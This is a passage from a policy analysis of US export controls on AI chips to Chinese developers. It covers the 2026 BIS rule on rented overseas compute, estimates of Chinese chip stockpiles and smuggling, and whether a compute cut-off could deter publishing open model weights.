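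As of early December, the rule has not forced any data centre to stop an existing service. A Chinese developer's rented compute could fall sharply in February or shrink gradually as contracts end and operators decline to renew them.

### Does it reach data centres inside the United States?

The licence requirement almost certainly does not cover chips bought and used in the United States. It applies to exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. An export leaves the United States, a re-export goes from one foreign country to another, and the export rules define an in-country transfer as a change of use or user within a single foreign country. If Nvidia sells chips to a data centre in Texas that rents them to Moonshot, the sale is none of these.

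BIS's explanation refers to data centres "wherever located". The phrase describes where exported chips may end up, though it seems to include American data centres. Elsewhere BIS writes of "overseas" and "foreign" data centres, and in the press release that accompanied the rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it says it is concerned about data centres in third countries. An American site might matter if its owner links it to a foreign one, because its computing could then count towards the 12,000,000 limit for chips sent to the foreign site.

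As a result, a Chinese developer may face fewer export restrictions on renting chips in Texas than in Thailand. American law forbids US companies to support foreign weapons programmes or military intelligence. This would cover a cloud company that knew its customer was doing such work, but it is not a general ban on serving Chinese AI developers. The Remote Access Security Act would give authority over access to controlled items to BIS, which could then write a rule for domestic data centres as well.

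In practice this gap may be the easiest to manage. A handful of large American companies own most of the suitable data centres in the United States. They have good reason to stay on good terms with the government, and several sell models that compete with the Chinese ones. If officials asked them to drop a customer, they would probably agree. That could make rentals in the United States a good tool for a conditional penalty, since access would be legal until the developer released its weights.

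### Five more countries, and threats to governments

The second main part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is. BIS judges that these countries have a higher than normal risk of diversion, and the Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt as long as they report monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption covers only this country-based requirement, so an American cloud company can buy chips for a data centre in Malaysia without a licence but still cannot rent more than the threshold amount to a Chinese developer.

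The country requirement is the more serious of the two for a local operator in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore. The operator could previously buy chips freely and decide later whom to serve, but now it has to apply before each purchase, and officials can ask who the tenants will be.

BIS also warned governments that Commerce will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may restrict imports from them, impose new licence requirements on chips exported to them or downgrade their standing in the export control system. It may put foreign companies and individuals involved in evasion on the Entity List, or temporarily ban exports to them. Governments that could lose their country's whole chip supply have a reason to police data centres that BIS could never inspect on its own. But Malaysia and Singapore are large trading partners of the United States and make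 or handle many of the electronics Americans buy, so tariffs would hurt both sides.

### Doubts about enforcement

BIS depends on data centres to identify their customers correctly, but a developer can hide its identity by renting through a reseller in a country with no restrictions, which may itself rent from another reseller. It could also fall outside the headquarters test by relocating its ultimate parent company. Opening an office in Singapore wouldn't be enough, because the test is based on where the ultimate parent is headquartered.

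Checking the amount of computing is also hard. A chip shipment leaves invoices and customs records, but a data centre can change within minutes how many chips it assigns to a customer. Only the operator's logs would show that a Chinese customer had used 2,000 H100s for a month and 700 during an inspection. BIS would need access to those logs, and an operator in another country may refuse, or local law may forbid it to share them.

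The rule's origins have also raised doubts. BIS stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, told Stan that this had never happened with a BIS rule. BIS must now interpret and enforce a complicated text it did not write. The rule's legal basis is also weaker than usual. An attorney quoted in Gear Live's account noted that Commerce has traditionally regulated goods in transit, and a company challenging the rule could argue that Congress would have little reason to consider the Remote Access Security Act if BIS already had the power. BIS would answer that it is regulating the chip and its use, which the 2018 statute plainly allows.

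These doubts may matter less than they would for an ordinary rule, because companies have reacted as though enforcement will be strict. AIAIAI.FYI, which relays reporting by SemiAnalysis, reports that Nvidia told its partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries and that banks put related loans on hold. It credits the news of the halted shipments to Chosun Biz, a South Korean business outlet. SemiAnalysis also tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers had delayed or cancelled, though that total comes from a single research firm and presumably includes projects that had little to do with Chinese AI models. Still, it makes sense that banks and suppliers would pull back. A bank that lends against a data centre's future rent stands to lose far more if the main tenant turns out to be illegal than it would earn in interest otherwise.

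### First effects on Chinese developers

In November 2026 Reuters reported that Z.ai had delayed its next model, GLM-5.5, and that Moonshot expected to take twelve months or longer between major models, up from about six. Moonshot relied on overseas computing and was looking for replacement capacity in Europe.

Z.ai has been on the Entity List since January 2025, yet it still released GLM-5.3 in October. If its later delay was due to tighter access to rented chips, then the rental controls slowed the company down, which almost two years on the list had not done.

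The evidence doesn't support a much stronger conclusion than that. Reuters relied on unnamed sources, and people close to a Chinese developer might exaggerate its troubles to win state support or to persuade Washington that the controls are harmful. Reuters also attributed the delay to American AI companies getting better at blocking distillation, which meant Chinese developers were losing access to stronger models' answers while they were losing chips. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much of the delay came from each cause. Since existing services had until February to obtain licences, any effect the rule had in November must have come from providers and lenders who pulled out early.

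Moonshot's interest in Europe makes sense because European countries are not among the five that now need a licence for every shipment, so operators there can still buy chips without telling BIS who will use them. But the restriction on serving Chinese companies applies in Europe as it does in Malaysia. A European data centre could lawfully rent Moonshot fewer than 760 H100s, which would help it serve customers but would hardly replace a training cluster. To get more, Moonshot would need a provider with a licence or one willing to break the rule. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to adapt by training at home and running their models for users abroad. This would leave the rented chips for the work that is easiest to divide among small sites, and would increase demand for the chips in China.

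If Moonshot goes from two major releases a year to one, it will release fewer of the open-weight models that some people worry about. But it would have no more reason than before to withhold the next model's weights.

### The rule applies whether or not a developer publishes

The rule limits Chinese companies equally, whether or not they publish their weights. BIS presents it as a way to keep them from getting around the existing chip controls. When the rule came out, the chairman of the House select committee praised it for closing loopholes and protecting "America's lead in the AI race" but did not mention open weights (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). The rule is a policy of denial, and it already takes away much of the compute that a penalty conditional on releasing weights could have threatened.

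A hypothetical Chinese developer rents 15,000 H100-equivalents in Malaysia. Before the rule, the United States might have threatened to cut these off only if the developer published its next model. If the developer put the chance of losing them at 70 per cent if it published and 10 per cent if it didn't, publishing would have increased its expected loss by 60 per cent of 15,000, or 9,000 H100-equivalents. Under the new rule, it might expect an 80 per cent chance of losing them whether or not it publishes. Publishing would then add nothing to its expected loss, and if the developer is going to lose paying customers for lack of chips anyway, giving the weights away may even look more attractive.

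Because licences are decided case by case, officials could make a data centre's licence depend on its Chinese customer keeping its most capable models closed, as with a sale of H200s. The developer in the example could then regain most of its 15,000 H100-equivalents by not publishing those models' weights. As of early December, BIS has not offered any developer such terms.

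## Estimating how long a stockpile lasts

A developer that loses its rented chips keeps the ones it owns. It can train at least one more model on them and publish the weights before a shortage of new chips hurts it, and it may hope that a trade deal will end the penalty first. How soon the shortage hurts depends on how many chips the developer owns, what it can do with them and how quickly they fall behind newer ones.

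### What 50,000 chips can do

Suppose a developer owns 50,000 H100s. At 40 per cent of its top speed, each performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. There are about 7.8 million seconds in 90 days, so together the chips perform

50,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations

That is well above the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10²⁶. It is also about 39 times the chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for the final training of V3.

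In May 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the largest models in the world use about 800 billion weights for each token, according to a leaked transcript excerpted in Ifeng Tech's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026). At six operations per weight per token, the 50,000 H100s could train a model of that size on about 33 trillion tokens in the 90 days. But Liang thought the training would take 50,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300s, which together have at least the computing power of 114,000 H100s, and his figure didn't include the chips needed for research. So 50,000 H100s would be enough to train another very large model, though perhaps not one that matches the best American models.

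A developer could get up to twice as much computation from the same chips by training with 8-bit numbers. But few developers could give every chip to one training run for three months, because they also have experiments to run and customers to serve.

### What China holds

The newsletter ChinaTalk has published two estimates of China's total compute. In the first, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria counted chips by how Chinese companies obtained them and estimated a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

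| How Chinese companies get the compute | H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese chipmakers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Renting abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |

About 1.8 million H100-equivalents are inside China, excluding the chips rented abroad, which are not part of a stockpile. The figure for lawful purchases is the most reliable, since Nvidia and AMD are public companies that report their sales. Zakaria estimated smuggling and renting with simulations that drew thousands of random values from ranges he judged plausible. One new smuggling case raised his median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

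In ChinaTalk's companion article, Nick Corvino estimated that serving Chinese users and training Chinese models needs an installed base of at least 558,000 H100-equivalents. He assumed that only 20 per cent of all the chips China has bought are working at any moment, because many are in transit, awaiting installation or held in reserve. This also gives a total of 2.8 million, but the agreement is weak support for either figure because his total depends heavily on the share assumed to be working. It would be 5.6 million at 10 per cent and 1.9 million at 30 per cent. If most of China's chips are idle, companies could respond to a cut-off by putting more of them to work.

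The research group Epoch AI used a narrower definition in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). It found that, excluding smuggled and rented chips, Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's leading AI compute at the end of 2025, or about a million H100-equivalents. Google alone had around five million.

The national total of chips matters even when the government penalizes only one developer, because a developer with few chips of its own can rent them from a Chinese cloud company. Chips that the cloud company bought before BIS required a licence carry no conditions on who may use them.

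### What DeepSeek holds

DeepSeek has disclosed very little about its chips. Anyong Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023) reports that DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s, the model before the H100. DeepSeek's paper on V3 mentions a cluster of 2,048 H800s, according to TechRadar's *A look at the unbelievable Nvidia GPU that powers DeepSeek's AI*. Together, the two clusters come to about 5,200 H100-equivalents.

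Outside estimates are much higher. In early 2025 SemiAnalysis believed that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which some people misreported as 50,000 H100s. heise online's *DeepSeek* gives the breakdown as 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s, plus the 10,000 A100s. An A100 counts as about 0.32 of an H100 and an H20 as 0.15, so the total is

10,000 × 0.32 + 10,000 + 10,000 + 30,000 × 0.15 ≈ 28,000 H100-equivalents

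DeepSeek could have bought all of these lawfully at the right time except the H100s, which the breakdown attributes to the grey market.

A third figure comes from the leaked transcript, according to which Liang told investors in May 2026 that DeepSeek had about 20,000 "H-equivalent" cards and that most had arrived in the previous month or two. If so, it had fewer than 10,000 at the start of the year, at most about a third of the outside estimate. Liang may have left out older chips or those that belong to High-Flyer, and he had good reason not to mention any smuggled ones. The transcript is probably genuine. *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (Li and Wen, 2026) reports that investors vouched for it, but that DeepSeek did not answer questions. The Low Down, which translated part of the transcript, notes that Liang has not confirmed it.

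The disagreement does not matter much for a penalty on release, because under either estimate DeepSeek could train another very large model within a year of losing its supply, as long as it gave that model most of its chips. It would need about seven and a half months to perform 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations on 20,000 H100-equivalents, or about five and a half months on 28,000.

It would still be far behind the largest American developers. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which is 50 to 125 times Liang's figure. DeepSeek also reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia*, 2026).

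### What Chinese companies could buy, and when

Most of the lawful foreign stock dates from periods when Nvidia was selling a chip that the rules did not yet cover. Each time BIS tightened the limits, Nvidia designed a slower version for China, and Chinese companies bought it until BIS restricted it too. The dates below for the A800, H800 and H20 come from Epoch AI, and the quantities come from ChinaTalk.

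| Nvidia chip | When Chinese companies could buy it freely | Number bought | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | Late 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | February 2024 to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

After April 2025, lawful sales nearly stopped. Fortune (2025) reported that President Trump offered that summer to let Nvidia sell to China again in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, but that Nvidia had sold no H20s to customers based in China in the quarter it reported that August. Chinese officials also discouraged companies from buying the H20, and China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in the chip.

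The January 2026 policy opened a new export route for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, which includes the H200. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100 but more and faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security caps shipments of each chip to China and Macau at half the number shipped to American customers. The exporter must also show that its Chinese sales will not delay American orders, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. The policy covers only exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan must pass through the country first. They incur a 25 per cent tariff there, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026).

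Even with these conditions, licensed exports could be large. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, BIS could license up to 500,000 for China, which would provide more computing power than all the chips Chinese companies had previously bought legally from foreign chipmakers. Actual deliveries are much less clear. ChinaTalk left H200 orders out of its count because they seemed to be in "regulatory limbo", and in April 2026 Epoch AI wrote that Nvidia was still preparing to export the chip. In January, Chinese customs reportedly turned H200s away before the government approved purchases by a few large companies. The chips that reached DeepSeek in the spring could have been H200s, but Liang did not say what they were.

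Every H200 that arrives also weakens a later threat to cut off supply, because the buyer can keep using the chip after the cut-off. A government that wanted to preserve its leverage would license chips in small, regular batches, so that no developer built up several years' supply.

Developers have good reason to stock up on chips before a ban. DeepSeek raised 50 billion yuan, about $7 billion, in its May funding round, and Liang told investors that ideally he would spend it all within six months because he would rather hold Nvidia cards than money in the bank. A public threat encourages this kind of buying. In November 2026, days before BIS released its rule on rented computing, Chinese companies were hurrying to secure Nvidia capacity because they feared new limits on remote use, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). Hoarding rented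 capacity offers little protection because the same rule can take it away, but a developer warned of a ban on sales could buy chips beforehand and keep them.

### How the stock loses its value

Chips wear out, but developers usually replace them because newer ones do more work for the same electricity. Liang told investors to write off Nvidia cards over about five years and Huawei cards over no more than three. Well before then, serving users takes up a growing share of the stockpile. According to ChinaTalk, the world's use of AI tokens is growing roughly fivefold a year. A developer that needs 10,000 H100s to serve its users today would need 50,000 in a year if its traffic grew at that rate, unless it reduced the computation needed per token.

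Better algorithms make up some of the difference. DeepSeek's current models save computation by passing each token through only a few of the many small "experts" in the network, according to their technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Chatham House argues that such gains have made chips a poor choke point, citing DeepSeek as a company that adapted to hardware limits. But Liang told investors that a lack of compute stopped DeepSeek from scaling up further, though he agreed that efficiency lets a company train a larger model on the same chips.

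Both can be right, because efficiency gains help a developer reach a fixed level of ability more than they help it keep up with rivals, who also use better algorithms. Suppose the same developer with 50,000 H100s gets no new chips. It starts by using 10,000 of its chips to serve users. Each year its traffic grows fivefold, the computation per token falls by a factor of three, and about 5 per cent of its chips fail. Leading developers' training runs grow fourfold a year, while the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three. The fourfold and threefold rates are rough versions of recent trends, and the failure rate is a guess.

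| Years after the cut-off | Chips left for training | Days to train a model that keeps pace with rivals | Days to train a model as able as the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40,000 | 116 | 116 |
| 1 | 30,800 | 600 | 50 |
| 2 | 17,300 | 4,300 | 30 |
| 3 | None | Not possible | Not possible |

After one year the developer would need about 20 months to train a model that matched its rivals' models, and by then the rivals would have better ones. It could still reproduce the ability of its first model in less than two months. By the third year, serving users would take up every chip. In practice the developer would raise prices or turn some users away long before that, which would leave chips for training but cost it money.

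If a government mainly fears that someone will publish a model with a particular dangerous ability, such as writing working cyberattacks, a cut-off gives it very little protection during the first two years, because the developer can reach that ability with fewer chips each year. The threat of a cut-off can deter a developer only by making it fear falling behind. It should therefore be most effective against developers that want to compete at the frontier and least effective against those content to publish good, cheap models a year late.

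### Signs that a stock is running out

Outsiders rarely see a developer's chips, but they can see its prices, the limits it puts on customers and the dates of its releases. DeepSeek's prices in 2026 show how hard these signals are to interpret.

DeepSeek launched V4-Pro in April at up to 12 times the price of its smaller Flash model. According to ARY News' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut on flagship V4‑Pro*, it blamed the price on "constraints in high-end compute capacity" and expected it to fall once Huawei delivered more chips in the second half of the year. A month later, DeepSeek made a 75 per cent discount permanent. In August it raised prices by as much as 1,100 per cent, according to Caixin Global's *DeepSeek launches V4-Pro and raises API prices by as much as 1,100%* (2026).

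The largest increase applied only to text that DeepSeek's servers had already processed and stored, for which it had charged almost nothing. The price of a million tokens of output rose from 6 yuan to 27 at busy times, slightly above the original launch price of about 24. DeepSeek also began charging half as much outside Beijing working hours. This discount is better evidence of a shortage than the price level, because a company with spare chips at midday has little reason to move customers to the night. But a company with no shortage might also offer it to get more use out of its hardware.

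Higher prices may not save many chips either. Liang told investors in May that DeepSeek could raise its prices by half, or even double them, with little effect on how many tokens customers used. If he was right, the August increase raised revenue more than it freed up capacity, and DeepSeek, which had just taken on outside investors, may have wanted the money.

OpenAI and Anthropic, which face no export controls on the chips they buy, also raised prices and limited use in early 2026 because demand was outrunning their capacity, according to Fortune (2026). Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent* reported that Amazon, Microsoft and some large Chinese cloud companies had raised prices by up to 463 per cent, and that the price of the memory used in AI chips had risen more than sixfold in six months. A developer in that market might ration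 its service even if it could buy any chip on sale.

Release dates are no easier to interpret. DeepSeek took 16 months to get from V3 to V4, but a developer may delay a release because it lacks chips, is moving its software to Huawei hardware or has not yet got a new method to work. Moonshot's longer gap between models may be due as much to American companies blocking distillation as to lost compute.

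An assessor would learn more by comparing the penalized developer with similar Chinese companies that can still get chips. If all of them raise prices and release models more slowly, the cause is probably the market or a control that affects everyone. If only the penalized developer does so, and it also starts renting older chips in China or drops its free service, its stockpile is probably running low.

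## Estimating what smuggling can replace

A developer that has lost its lawful supply can still buy chips from smugglers. The more of the loss it replaces this way, the larger *r* becomes in the inequality and the weaker the threat. Everyone in the trade has a reason to hide it, and the best estimates of its size each have a range spanning a factor of five or more. They count only chips that physically reach China, not those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

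### How many chips reach China

Most later estimates build on one from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) put the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. The researchers simulated smuggling by shell companies that buy small quantities from resellers and by working cloud companies that buy in bulk and send part of their stock on to China. They took the number of companies and the size of orders from news reports where they could, and guessed elsewhere. They also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though sellers can advertise chips they don't have.

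A newer estimate, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), covers smuggling to the end of 2025. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of China's total compute, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two calculations, one based on chips leaving lawful supply chains and the other on chips for sale in China.

The first calculation starts from indictments and news investigations, which together allege the diversion of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up almost 90 per cent of that. One concerns employees of the American server maker Supermicro (141,000), and the other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore (111,000). Suppose that three quarters of the Supermicro hardware and half of the Megaspeed hardware really reached China. The total falls to about 191,000, and Epoch AI's allowance for inaccurate reports, a further 20 per cent,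 brings it down to 153,000. If investigators and journalists discover a quarter of all smuggling, the true figure is

153,000 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000 H100-equivalents

At a discovery rate of 10 per cent the estimate would be 1.5 million, and at 80 per cent it would be 190,000. Epoch AI's range for this method is 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the discovery rate accounts for nearly all the uncertainty. Nobody knows that rate for chips. Epoch AI based its guess of 25 per cent partly on tax evasion, where authorities detect about a quarter of cases, and corporate fraud, where they detect about a third.

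The second calculation multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. With 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, the total is 120,000 chips. Epoch AI thinks about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which raises the total to about 146,000.

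| Period | Earlier estimate, in H100-equivalents | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1,289,000) |

Epoch AI's figures are higher mainly because it assumes that smugglers moved newer chips. It thinks that about half of the smuggled chips that arrived in 2025 were from Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that includes the B200. The rough agreement between the three estimates is less reassuring because they are not fully independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's method for counting sellers.

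Trade statistics offer a more independent check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Selling controlled chips is legal inside China, so an importer has little reason to hide them from Chinese customs. If the $3.2 billion gap consists of the same mix of servers as in the Supermicro case, it amounts to about 180,000 H100-equivalents through Malaysia alone. Smuggling may not explain the whole gap, since countries often disagree about where a shipment came from when it passed through a third port.

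Very little of this trade leaves documents that outsiders can find. In *Covert Compute*, a study for the research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) searched Chinese government records and found universities and institutes buying just 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about six months. Trade data also showed 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million over three years. Kondi thinks these figures almost certainly understate the problem. At the other extreme, Nanos and colleagues wrote in December 2026 that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, that is over a million H100s, though the total may include chips that arrived during 2026.

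For a penalty on a Chinese developer, smuggled chips' share of China's compute matters more than their share of the world's. Nvidia dismisses smuggling as "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That is defensible globally, since Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up only about 3 per cent of the world's compute.

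### Megaspeed and Apex

The Megaspeed case shows how hard it is to tell smuggling from lawful renting, even after years of investigation. The company became an official Nvidia cloud partner in November 2023 and imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, more than any other company in Southeast Asia according to press reports. Its customers included Alibaba, which set up Apex Enterprise Solutions in Singapore in July 2023.

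Apex paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance to rent computing in Southeast Asia, a person familiar with the deal told Reuters (*What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US*, AsiaOne, 2026). In return, Apex received a claim on some of their assets. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, pledged equipment to Apex in June 2024 (Annabelle Liang, *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*, 2026). Speedmatrix reportedly ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor (Tan, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, 2026).

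None of this proves smuggling. Reuters' source called such prepayments common, and a lender that takes equipment as security may never possess it. The suspicion arises because Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at the company's sites. Epoch AI therefore puts the number that went to China anywhere from zero to 50,000.

The Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments (2026). In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for its records of sales to the company. The next month Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and US and Singaporean officials inspected its premises and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in the criminal investigation. Stanciuc (2026) relayed a less flattering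 New York Times account, in which the Commerce inquiry stalled after Nvidia's lawyer intervened. The departments issued their joint statement a week later and complained in it of "inaccurate information" in public reporting.

BIS added Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies to the Entity List in a rule published in the Federal Register on 25 November 2026. The restrictions took effect two days earlier, when the rule became public, according to IANS's *US curbs exports to Megaspeed, Alibaba unit* (2026). BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were diverting advanced chips or would do so, but did not find that they had. According to Bot Mutiny, BIS did not name any chips or sites in the rule or mention Alibaba as Apex's parent.

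Alibaba denies any diversion by Apex, called the listing "erroneous" and promised to pursue every legal option. Megaspeed said it conducted "legitimate and lawful business" and that Alice Huang had left in August 2025. It says no verifiable evidence supports the reports about it, and it has hired outside lawyers to investigate them. Singapore has been investigating Megaspeed since February 2025 over possible false declarations in buying servers, but US prosecutors had not announced charges against it when BIS made the listing.

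The listing came about 17 months after Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed, so it probably cut off few new Nvidia chips. It also followed weeks of scandal over ties between Nvidia's leadership and Alice Huang, whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence, an allegation China denies. A Chinese developer could not tell how much the timing depended on evidence about chips and how much on politics, and had no reason to connect the listing with Alibaba's release of the Qwen weights.

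### What US prosecutors have charged

By mid-November 2026 the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations of chip smuggling, according to the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice. The quantities below come from Epoch AI's reading of the main cases. The values for Hao Global and ALX Solutions are estimates based on $25,000 a chip, about what H100s cost in other cases Epoch AI lists.

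| US case | Chips | H100-equivalents | Value before resale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | About 80,000 | About 141,000 | $2.5 billion |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 | About $44 million |
| ALX Solutions | About 1,600 | About 1,600 | About $40 million |
| Janford Realtor | 400 | 126 | Not given |

In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that employees steered servers to a front company, which sent most of them to China through brokers. The indictment explicitly states that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. At the average value per H100-equivalent across the whole case, that is about 29,000 H100-equivalents in two months, more than DeepSeek's founder said his company owned a year later. Most of these allegations have not been tested in court, although the Hao Global figure comes from a plea agreement.

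The Supermicro case also shows how unstable the estimates are. Before that indictment, known US prosecutions covered only a few thousand chips in total. Another case of the same size would raise the known total by half.

### The allegations about DeepSeek and Moonshot

Several reports have accused DeepSeek of using smuggled chips. In June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters that the company had large volumes of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get around export controls. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model on several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this and called such smuggling far-fetched. Two months later another US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained the model on Blackwells, probably in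 Inner Mongolia.

DeepSeek did not respond when reporters asked about these accounts. Its paper on V3 describes training on H800s, which it could have bought lawfully. The December report is hard to reconcile with what DeepSeek's founder told investors in May 2026. Even 4,000 B200s would equal about 9,100 H100s, which is nearly all the computing power the company had at the start of the year, judging by his figures. Either the number of Blackwells was at the low end or he left some chips out.

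Traces of a chip in an AI model may not show whether the chip was smuggled or rented. In November 2026, researchers found traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). A model trained on a rented Blackwell in Osaka should look the same as one trained on a smuggled Blackwell in Beijing.

According to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of getting advanced chips both directly and through clusters in Thailand. Getting them directly suggests smuggling, but using the Thai clusters may have been ordinary renting, which was mostly legal at the time.

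### How much smuggling would help one developer

Smuggled chips cost roughly one and a half to two times the normal price. Epoch AI records one broker selling $180 million worth of hardware for $230 million and another selling about $50 million worth for $103 million. A developer buying 10,000 H100s, which normally cost $25,000 each, would pay between $125 million and $250 million extra. DeepSeek raised about $7 billion in May 2026, so it could afford that. Price alone is unlikely to stop a well-funded developer, though the premium would matter more to a small one with little revenue.

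Maintenance is a bigger nuisance because Nvidia supports only products sold through authorized channels, so the owner of a smuggled server cannot send it back when a chip fails. Repairs have become easier to get as the black market has grown. Reuters reported in July 2025 that around a dozen small firms in Shenzhen were repairing banned Nvidia chips, including one that repaired up to 500 a month. A developer relying on these firms would still have more machines out of service than a company with a support contract, and it would need to buy spares.

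Assembling a large cluster is harder. Training needs thousands of similar chips with fast links between them, while many Chinese sellers handle a few dozen or a few hundred at a time. Bigger orders attract attention. One for 2,400 H100s was large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia, although the broker reportedly completed the order. Those chips could have repeated the final training of DeepSeek's V3 in about 48 days. A developer can therefore still train a good model on smuggled chips, but a frontier run on 50,000 or more is much less likely. Small, mismatched batches of smuggled servers are enough to run a model for users.

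The share of lost computing power that smuggling can replace depends heavily on how much a developer needs. Suppose a developer could obtain two orders a year, one of 2,400 H100s and one of 4,800, the largest that Epoch AI lists for a single Chinese broker. If the penalty took away 15,000 H100-equivalents, these 7,200 chips would replace 48 per cent of the loss. Alibaba would need far more. At the price of the Osaka contract, Apex's $4.2 billion would rent about 52,000 B200s for three years, equal to roughly 120,000 H100s. The same two orders would replace 6 per cent of that. To replace it all, Alibaba would need a quarter of everything Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought into China in 2025.

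Cutting off one Chinese firm may be harder than cutting off the whole country. A ban on the country has to stop chips only at the border, but a ban on one firm also has to stop it from getting chips that are already in China, where the United States has almost no power. The firm could buy from the same sellers as everyone else, ask another company to buy for it or rent from a domestic cloud provider. American investigators could concentrate on the firm's suppliers and data centres, and closely scrutinise anyone caught selling to it. But a penalty on a single firm would barely affect the supply of smuggled chips, and 15,000 H100-equivalents is only about 3 per cent of Epoch AI's estimate for 2025.

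Smuggling is a worse substitute for each Chinese developer when all of them are restricted at once. ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies rented about a million H100-equivalents abroad, more than twice the number that Epoch AI thinks smugglers delivered in 2025. If the November 2026 rule removes most of that rented computing, the companies that used it will compete for the same smuggled chips and drive up prices.

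A developer that has lost its lawful supply also has less to fear from being caught using smuggled chips. While it can still buy H200s under licence, it risks losing those purchases if it is caught. After a full cut-off, the United States has little more to take away, and the people most exposed to arrest are brokers and sellers outside China. A government that wants the penalty to deter smuggling as well as releasing weights would therefore do better to leave the developer some lawful supply.

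### Chip location checks and other remedies

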